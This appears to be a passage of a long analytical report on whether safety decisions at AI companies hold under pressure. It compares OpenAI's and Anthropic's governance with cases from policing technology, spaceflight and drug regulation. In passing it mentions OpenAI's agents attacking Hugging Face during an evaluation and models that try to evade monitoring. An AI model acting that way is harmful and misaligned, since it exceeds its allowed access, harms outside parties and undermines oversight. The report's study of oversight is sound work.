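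The board objected in public. Smith paused the project on 5 June, and nine members, a majority of the board, resigned the next day, saying they had lost faith in the company. The board's advice had held for only weeks because the board had no formal authority over what Smith announced. Its public criticism achieved more than its vote had, but the members who resigned could no longer object to the next proposal from within the board.

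The earlier decision on facial recognition lasted much longer. In December 2025, more than six years after Axon accepted the board's advice, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list. Smith described the trial as early research, not a product launch. Police technology had improved in the meantime, which could be a legitimate reason to reconsider. But most of the people who recommended the original limit had left the board three years earlier.

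### The cases compared

The table sets these cases beside Altman's dismissal. "None known" means that there is no public sign of organised opposition.

| Decision | Who decided | Known cost | Who opposed it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Management | Public embarrassment | More than 2,000 employees | Nine days |
| Axon board's advice against a Taser drone trial, 2022 | Advisory board | A possible product | Chief executive | A few weeks |
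| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Threatened loss of nearly all staff | Staff, executives and investors | Less than five days |
| Two delayed OpenAI models, by spring 2026 | Committee of the nonprofit's board | Not public | Nobody, according to Kolter | Not public |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Management | Two weeks of training on its latest models | None known | Two weeks |
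| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Management | Eleven days and an abandoned training run | None known | Eleven days |
| Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, 2026 | Management | A $200 million contract and exclusion from defence work | Pentagon and president | Almost nine months by 20 November, and still in force |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | Management | At least six weeks, and other work for more than 100 staff | None known | Until January 2027 at the earliest |

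Managers made or accepted every decision that held, but their support was not enough by itself, since Google's managers dropped their own council. The outcomes in the table track internal opposition more closely. All three failures met strong opposition inside the company, from staff, the chief executive or both, while the decisions that held met no opposition or met it from outside. A company needs its own people to carry out a decision, whereas the Pentagon, an outside opponent, was only a customer.

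Eight cases are too few to prove this, and their features tend to occur together. A chief executive who supports a pause can explain it to staff and reassure investors, and does not lead opposition to it, so the table cannot separate the effect of management's support from the effect of weak opposition. Separating them would require a case in which a board ordered a long and costly halt, the chief executive fought it, and the staff were divided, but no such case is on the public record.

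### Short decisions are weak evidence

A decision that has to last only two weeks is also more likely to survive than one that has to last a year. Suppose that a decision has the same probability h of collapsing each week. Its chance of lasting n weeks is then

(1 − h)ⁿ

A pause that holds for two weeks reveals very little about whether the decision behind it was fragile or sturdy. If a fragile decision has a 5% chance of failing each week and a sturdy one has a 1% chance, their chances of lasting two weeks are 90% and 98%. Over 39 weeks, about the length of Anthropic's refusal by late November, the chances are 14% and 68%, so the sturdy decision is about five times as likely to last that long.

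In practice, the risk varies over time. It was probably highest in the first days after Altman's dismissal, when staff and investors were still choosing sides, and a new contract negotiation or a rival's product launch could raise it again. Even so, Anthropic's refusal is much better evidence of durability than either of OpenAI's pauses.

Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon is poor evidence about whether a board can act against its chief executive, because nobody had to win a vote against him, find a successor or persuade employees that their leader had misled the company. OpenAI's committee is the closest comparison, since it is legally independent of management and has delayed models. The absence of conflict could mean that the committee works, because managers who expect it to object may fix a problem before asking for approval. Kolter's account of delays caused by questions fits this explanation.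 But a timid committee would produce the same record. A case in which managers resisted a request from the committee and lost would help show which explanation is right.

### Reversals that nobody sees

Companies choose which safety decisions to publicise, and this probably makes them look more durable than they are. Suppose companies make 20 safety decisions and ten of them hold. If the public hears about nine of the ten that hold but only two of the ten that fail, 82% of the decisions it hears about will have held, compared with 50% of all the decisions made.

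Although the numbers are invented, real counts are likely to have this bias. After a pause ends, a company can announce it and describe the improvements made. It has no similar reason to announce that a committee asked for a month's delay and settled for a week, or that managers talked a worried director out of asking for one. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill pointed out to Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to disclose much about how they are governed. A success rate based on their announcements could therefore be badly wrong.

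The same difficulty affects decisions that were public from the start. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public and then, in the words of a timeline by The Next Web, "released that model anyway". The decision to withhold the model held if Anthropic had built the safeguards it was waiting for, but failed if the company released the model because competitors were catching up. The order of events fits both explanations, and only the company's internal records could show which is right.

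OpenAI could answer some of these questions about its own decisions. Its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. In September 2026, shortly before the first report was due, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the Safety and Security Committee had required safeguards or delayed or halted a model, and what part the committee had played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

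## What do decisions under pressure in spaceflight and medicine show?

AI companies keep most of their records private, but spaceflight and medicine have left fuller ones, partly because disasters led to public inquiries. In each of the four cases here, experts urged caution while other people had money, a schedule or a reputation at stake. The cases are famous because they ended dramatically, so they cannot show how often caution prevails, but they are better evidence of why it did or did not prevail in each case.

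### Challenger: a warning reversed in half an hour

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), which worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Cold stiffens rubber, so the engineers feared the rings would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas.

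According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol's engineers presented their case to NASA by telephone the evening before the launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past a seal on that flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

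NASA's booster managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the shuttle might not be able to fly until April if NASA adopted it. The data were ambiguous, because soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that the colder flight had much more soot, but he could not quantify the danger when NASA asked him to.

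Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed the photographs of the soot again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Mason and Lund, made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA it recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing everyone on board.

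Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always needed to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. But that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that they could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

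Hardy's remark shows that he was unwilling to overrule Thiokol, so the launch would probably not have gone ahead that morning if Thiokol's managers had kept to their first answer. The commission concluded that they gave way "in order to accommodate a major customer". But Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and that the private discussion had brought out tests in which badly cut O-rings still sealed. Those tests were relevant, but they showed how much damage a ring could withstand, whereas the engineers were worried about how quickly a cold one would move into place. The commission's explanation therefore seems more likely.

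When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The engineers' silence looked like agreement, as silence does in laboratory studies of conformity. Their disagreement never reached the senior officials in charge of the launch, four of whom testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. One of the four, launch director Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. That was easy to say after the accident, but he could not have acted on a warning he never received. A board that relies on managers to pass on their staff's objections has the same weakness. It can reduce this risk by letting staff who lose an argument about safety take their objections straight to the directors.

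### A rival explanation of the launch

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a different account, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept the risk. Each time a shuttle landed safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers treated that amount of damage as normal, and slightly worse damage seemed tolerable on the next flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In her view, the managers were largely following their organisations' usual rules that evening and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

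Some of the Rogers Commission's own evidence supports her. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 it formally restricted launches after a seal failed in flight, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. NASA did not class erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it and track it from flight to flight. In its chapter on the history of the fault, the commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk".

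The two accounts overlap, but they suggest different remedies. If a customer's pressure on one evening caused the reversal, braver or more independent managers might have prevented it. If standards had slipped over several years, even those managers could have approved the launch without feeling any pressure, and NASA would have needed a temperature limit set long before anyone wanted to break it. Lund's testimony supports the commission on one point, because he described a change from Thiokol's normal relationship with NASA. Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers had so little to appeal to. NASA had no rule about the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy could honestly say that the flight broke no launch rule.

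### How Frances Kelsey used a 60-day deadline

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before. In recollections the FDA published, she says her supervisors chose her because she was new and the case looked easy.

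By law, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. But a reviewer could declare an application incomplete and list what was missing, and the company then had to send more evidence and wait through another review. According to the writer Jennifer Vanderbes in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, a friend named Barbara Moulton told Kelsey about this option.

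Kelsey only had to explain why Merrell had not shown that thalidomide was safe, not prove that it was dangerous. Many of the doctors' reports in Merrell's application were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application with her found problems too, and any one of the three could hold it up by objecting. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a medical journal about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking the drug for some time. She asked Merrell for more information, and then for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

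Merrell had strong reasons to press Kelsey. It had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018), and hoped to sell it before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, "peppered Kelsey with phone calls, letters and visits". In September 1961 the company brought its investigators to a meeting with the FDA, and some of them accused the agency of obstruction. Kelsey recalled that the criticism stopped when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because everyone could see there were no data.

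On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey had held out for more than a year, but she had not predicted that babies would be born without arms or legs, and she admitted the news surprised her. If thalidomide had been harmless, people would probably remember the same letters, if at all, as red tape. The letters would still have been reasonable, because the company had not supplied the evidence the law required.

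The procedure also restrained the reviewers. They had to be specific about what was missing, and Kelsey thought it unfair to hold back an objection until the 60 days were nearly over. A company could therefore see what it had to do to win approval. Zico Kolter says requests for information from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have delayed models in a similar way, but outsiders do not know whether the committee must give written reasons or meet a deadline.

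Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the market, but doctors still gave it to patients. Merrell had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing, and told some of them that approval was close and that they need not keep careful records. The FDA did not learn how many doctors had received it until April 1962. It eventually linked these supplies to about ten American births with limb deformities, and thalidomide obtained abroad to at least seven more. An AI company could similarly weaken a decision to withhold a model by quietly giving many people access under the label of testing.

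### Torcetrapib: a trial that stopped in a day

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib would prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial, in which 15,067 high-risk patients took either an existing drug, atorvastatin, or atorvastatin with torcetrapib. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking torcetrapib.

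In Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, an independent data safety monitoring board could see which group each patient was in. It reviewed deaths every month, and heart attacks, strokes and other outcomes every three months. DAIC (2006) reported that the board told Pfizer early on the morning of 2 December 2006 that it had found a problem. By then, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, which was almost exactly the same size. Pfizer ended the trial and the whole development programme that day.

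The decision was expensive. The trial alone cost $800 million, according to Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006). Pharmafile's *Cholesterol drug failure hits Pfizer* reports that analysts had thought torcetrapib might earn $20 billion in its best year, and that Pfizer's shares fell 13% in early trading. The company had held an upbeat meeting with analysts only two days earlier.

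Monitoring boards have to avoid mistaking bad luck for a dangerous drug. By convention, researchers call a difference between two groups statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. But a board checks the results repeatedly as they accumulate, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If it checked five times and stopped the trial at any significant difference, it would wrongly stop about 14% of trials in which the drug had no effect.

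Researchers therefore set a stricter stopping boundary before the trial begins. For example, *The need for a large-scale trial of fibrate therapy in diabetes* describes the protocol for FIELD, a trial of another heart drug in people with diabetes. FIELD's board could make up to five formal checks of deaths from coronary heart disease, with a boundary of three standard deviations. Chance produces a gap that large about three times in 1,000 at any single check, so the risk of a false alarm over all five is at most 1.5%. The sponsor and the trial's managers were not allowed to see the interim results on deaths.

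The same measure can be applied to torcetrapib. If the drug had no effect, each death would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the gap in standard deviations would be roughly

(82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) ≈ 2.7

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in 1,000. The gap is strong evidence, but a board that applied FIELD's boundary mechanically to these deaths would have let the trial continue.

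Boards treat such boundaries as guidelines and also use their judgement. The board overseeing the torcetrapib trial had seen an excess of heart problems as well as deaths. Breitner, Martin and Meinert (2006) explain in *The Suspension of Treatments in ADAPT* that boards usually require less certainty to stop a trial for harm than to declare that a drug works. They were defending their decision to suspend the drugs in ADAPT, an Alzheimer's prevention trial, after other trials had linked one of the drugs, celecoxib, to heart problems. Nissen (2006) had complained in *ADAPT* that stopping without rigorous procedures left data that nobody could interpret reliably. Stopping a trial early can therefore protect its participants but leave it unclear whether the drug is safe.

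Waiting for stronger evidence also has risks, but an editorial by two cardiologists, Gorm Boje Jensen and John Hampton, defended the board for continuing until it was reasonably confident of harm. They argued that stopping on weak evidence could deny a useful drug to far more people than were in the trial. They also recommended that such boards have no more than five members, all with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the result. PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007) summarises the editorial. The final analysis supported the decision to stop: death rates were 1.2% with the drug and 0.8% without it, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010).

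The board could only advise Pfizer to stop, so its legal power does not explain why the company complied at once. Secrecy probably helped, because managers who did not know the drug was in trouble could not lobby to save it. The trial's chairman, Philip Barter, called the news "totally unexpected" in the company's announcement and said that only the board had seen the safety data by group (Pfizer, 2006). The evidence had also destroyed most of the drug's commercial value, since regulators were unlikely to approve a heart medicine that seemed to kill patients. Pfizer had expected the drug to be very profitable, but it now had little to gain by fighting for it. An AI company's board may face a harder situation, in which a model looks dangerous but would still sell extremely well.

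### Aducanumab: an expert vote that changed little

Another advisory body had much less influence over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It later concluded from fuller data that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

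The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the measure was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The panel had not voted on whether amyloid removal met that standard. Three of its members, Aaron Kesselheim, David Knopman and Joel Perlmutter, resigned within days.

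FDA officials may have sincerely thought that the amyloid results justified giving patients access to the drug, so the patient groups' campaign for approval does not prove that the officials gave in to pressure. The law let them disagree with the panel, and because they used a different standard of evidence, they did not have to answer the objection the panel had voted on.

The resignations did not reverse the approval. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did more to limit the drug's use by restricting coverage in 2022 to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024. The FDA had the authority to allow the drug's sale, but Medicare had much of the control over whether patients received it, because it would have to pay.

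### Who has to prove what

The table compares the position of the people who urged caution in each case.

| Case | Burden of proof | Legal force | Rules agreed in advance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | In practice on the engineers, to show danger | None over their own managers | No temperature limit for the joints | Employees of a NASA contractor |
| Thalidomide | On the company, to show safety | Could keep the drug off the market | A 60-day deadline and written reasons | Government reviewers |
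| Torcetrapib | On the board, to show likely harm | Advice only | Regular reviews of deaths and other outcomes | Outside experts who alone saw the results by group |
| Aducanumab | On the company, to show benefit | Advice only | None that bound the FDA to the vote | Outside experts |

Legal authority and independence don't fully explain the outcomes. Torcetrapib's board and aducanumab's panel both consisted of outsiders who could only advise, yet only the board's advice was followed. Pfizer could not plausibly explain the deaths another way, whereas the FDA could approve aducanumab under a different standard. Kelsey had legal authority, but it helped her largely because Merrell had to supply the missing evidence.

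The burden of proof matters most when evidence is ambiguous. Suppose directors think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. They will release it if their rule is to halt a release only when they are 95% sure of danger, but hold it back if their rule is to release only when they are 95% sure of safety. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the directors put the probability of danger between 5% and 95%.

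A company can choose this rule deliberately. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of holding back a safe one, a halt is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. That is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

If a disaster would be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, directors should halt the release whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. Asking the safety team to prove that the model is dangerous would then be a serious mistake, even if everybody judged the evidence honestly. If an unnecessary delay were nearly as bad as the disaster, as it might be for a drug that could save many lives, the threshold would be close to 50%.

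Writing the rule down is not enough, however. NASA's reviews officially required contractors to certify that their equipment was ready, yet at Thiokol the burden of proof shifted to the engineers in one evening, and Lund did not notice until several days later. To guard against this, a chair could read out the agreed question just before the vote, such as "Has the company shown that this model is safe enough to release?" Requiring more votes for a release than for a halt would also help keep the burden of proof on the company.

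### When nobody can count the harm

The board monitoring the torcetrapib trial could compare deaths in two groups of about 7,500 people each, who differed, apart from chance, only in the drug they took. The directors of an AI company rarely have such a comparison, because once the company releases a model, they can't observe what would have happened without it. The worst outcomes might also happen only once, or harm people who never used the model, so the directors can't wait for a statistically convincing number of them.

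AI companies have to rely on indirect measures instead, such as whether a model helps testers with a dangerous task or tries to evade monitoring. They can set limits on these measures in advance, like the triggers in some AI safety policies. But a good score on an indirect measure can be misleading. Barter and colleagues found that after a year, patients taking torcetrapib had 72% more good cholesterol and 25% less bad cholesterol than at the start. The drug did very well on the measures that had made it promising, and Pfizer discovered the problem only because the board was also counting deaths.

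## Who can stop a leading AI company today?

Directors of an AI company will rarely have evidence as clear as the deaths in the torcetrapib trial, so their legal powers matter more.

Anthropic described its governance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share sale, and filed its proposed charter and the trust's governing agreement with it. OpenAI made its main commitments in a memorandum that its nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General (2025). These documents largely determine who can stop a model's release, who can override that decision, who must be told, and who can go to court.

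### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

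Anthropic's original announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described trustees who would choose a growing portion of the board, eventually a majority. They now elect and can remove four of the seven directors. Their power comes from the only Class T share, which has no financial value and never expires.

Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees influence releases mainly by choosing and advising directors. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, so it can order managers to hold a model back. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on such a decision. Directors can therefore stop a release they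 know about, but they may not hear of every difficult case in time.

The trust also needs to fill all four of its seats to have a majority on the board. Only three were filled in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to halt a release and the other three had opposed them, Dario Amodei could have decided the outcome. He probably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal.

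Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this view. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust apparently appointed both, which gives them some independence from management. But they would still have to rely on Anthropic's staff, or on experts they found themselves, to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

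### When Anthropic's board and trust must both agree

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing risks as its models improve, leaves most decisions to managers. They assess the dangers in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

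The trustees have no general authority over releases, but the policy has one exception. Anthropic might argue that its model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose unavoidable risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on that argument, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block the plan by withholding approval.

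The exception covers the argument that executives are most likely to find attractive when a rival is catching up. Trustees without a financial stake have less reason to want it to be true. It is hard to decide when a report relies "heavily" on the argument. If managers decide this themselves, they could avoid the vote by giving more space to other reasons. Sharma also thinks investors should ask who ensures the approvals come before the release, and how the company would resolve a disagreement between managers, the board and the trust.

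### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders control another special share through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock does not dilute those votes, and the founders would keep them even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

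This arrangement removes one source of pressure on safety decisions. Public shareholders angry about a delayed model could sell their shares but could not vote in new directors. Amazon and Google could not either, because they mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one.

Unless most of the founders agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so a dispute between founders would give the public real influence. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. KSL reports that directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. Such staggered terms, once a common defense against hostile takeovers, would make it harder for shareholders to replace directors after an unpopular decision, although the trust could still remove the directors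 it had chosen.

### Who can change the trust

A trust protects safety decisions only if the people who dislike them cannot easily abolish it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to change Anthropic's trust at the time. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect investors. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful.

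*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that nobody could tell how strong the failsafe was without knowing its thresholds. A few large investors together, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have been able to reach them.

The 2026 arrangement gave the people who work at Anthropic more of this power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on a few specified matters. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

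This reduces the danger that investors will remove the trust for profit. But OpenAI's executives and staff defeated its board in 2023, not its shareholders' votes. If the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff wanted him back, the staff could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did, but they would also have a legal way to help the other founders overrule the trust. The founders couldn't do this without the employees, so staff who agreed with the trustees could protect them. The employees' vote will help a safety decision hold only if the trust and the board can persuade employees that the decision was right.

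### Who can enforce the trust

The trust agreement gives the trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the founders' special share the right to enforce it. Other shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they, alone or as a group, have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep that holding throughout the lawsuit. The 10% calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own.

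Before the share sale, KSL put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. If, for illustration, a third of the shares had no votes, 10% of the voting shares would be worth about $100 billion. Someone who first bought shares in November 2026 could not qualify before November 2027 unless they joined a group that already qualified.

A shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, but that lawsuit would concern how directors balanced profit against the public benefit and would not enforce the trust agreement. If the trustees, the founders and the company all ignored the agreement, only a very large investor could ask a court to uphold it. A member of the public who owned no shares could not bring either kind of lawsuit.

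Anthropic also has to warn the trustees before it makes some decisions. Under the charter in force before the share sale, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, according to loops. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene. The rule may not cover an ordinary release, because it is uncertain whether selling customers access to a model would count as a transfer.

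### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

Under the memorandum, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the more direct power to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The nonprofit keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors through a special class of stock called Class N. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry no votes.) Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If votes follow the stakes of October 2025, the nonprofit holds 26%, so shareholders who wanted to remove a director against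 its wishes would need about 90% of the remaining votes, and they could not choose the replacement. Still, a director who voted for an expensive halt would have some reason to worry about the shareholders.

In safety and security decisions, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule gives a director who wants to stop a release a strong answer to complaints about lost revenue. But outsiders cannot observe what directors consider, so a director could approve a release for the sake of the share price and cite the mission as the reason.

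### What the committee has to approve

Release decisions ordinarily still start with managers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The documents do not explain how this fits with the committee's approval right. The committee may have to approve each model before release, or the chief executive's decision could stand unless the committee objects. If the members are divided, busy or badly informed, the release waits under the first reading but goes ahead under the second. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified about its "final review" of models, which suggests that it normally looks at them before release. The framework does not settle the question because OpenAI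 wrote the current version in April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain notes that the framework does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards.

The extent of the committee's authority is also uncertain. It oversees "model development and deployment", but the memorandum mentions halting only a release, not a training run or a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, so a power to halt only releases could not have been used in time. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's full powers. It also has not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain has asked it to do so, which would be an easy way to prevent a dispute over jurisdiction during a crisis.

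### Who could overrule the committee

The memorandum does not explicitly give anyone the power to override a halt. The nonprofit's full board would be the most likely to try, because the committee is part of it. OpenAI promised that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but in the next sentence it promised only to notify the Attorney General before making any material change. A board that wanted to weaken the committee could cite the second promise, and the Attorney General could cite the first to oppose this.

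Almost everyone on that board is also a director of the company. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only exception. It warns that directors used to thinking about the business may not change their outlook when they meet as the nonprofit. Two directors who had recently joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The nonprofit also holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This could make its directors reluctant to approve long delays.

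The memorandum includes some remedies. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. The committee's chair, unlike the other members, may not be a director of the company, but can observe all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. By late October 2026, OpenAI also had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

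It appears to have met that deadline. In September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as a director. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano's expertise may matter more than his single vote on the nonprofit's board, because he is better placed than most directors to notice what is missing from a safety report, but two people still cannot outvote the other directors.

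According to Not For Private Gain, by September the nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive and no known staff to support the committee's part-time members. The memorandum already requires the company to supply, without charge, the staff, research access and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee still lacks staff, the nonprofit has apparently not insisted that the company provide them.

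### The attorneys general

OpenAI has a legal supervisor that Anthropic lacks. State attorneys general enforce the duties of OpenAI's nonprofit, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to do so. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That office obtained commitments much like California's, including that the committee can halt releases.

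California must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a reduction in the nonprofit's rights over directors. The state can hire experts to examine these proposals at the nonprofit's expense. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available to meet the office twice a year.

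None of these provisions requires OpenAI to tell the Attorney General that the committee has halted a model, or that managers have released one against its advice. The Attorney General might learn about either decision at a quarterly meeting, perhaps months later. Even a much faster lawsuit might not help, because a company can't fully undo the release of a dangerous model.

Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Employees, customers and members of the public are not parties to it, so they would have to persuade an attorney general to act. Not For Private Gain argues that both attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They would have to prove that the reasons were commercial, which would be difficult if the directors had recorded only arguments about the mission. The threat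 of a lawsuit should work better against an open attempt to abolish the committee. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the other side's written consent.

### Two kinds of protection

The table gives the answers for both companies as far as their documents settle them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Management or the board; also the trust, if the case for release relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models | Management, or the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
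| Who can override that? | The board can overrule management; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Nobody has an explicit power to overrule the committee, but the nonprofit's board might try to change its authority |
| Who must be told? | The trust, before certain transfers of models or shares (under the charter before the share sale) | The California Attorney General, before changes to the committee's authority or the nonprofit's control |
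| Who can go to court? | Trustees, the company, the founders and shareholders with 10% can enforce the trust | The attorneys general |

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a finished model next week, and an outside expert has convincing evidence that it is dangerous. To stop the release, the expert would need to persuade a majority of one committee at OpenAI, or normally a majority of the board at Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who refused to listen, but finding willing and qualified successors might take more than a week.

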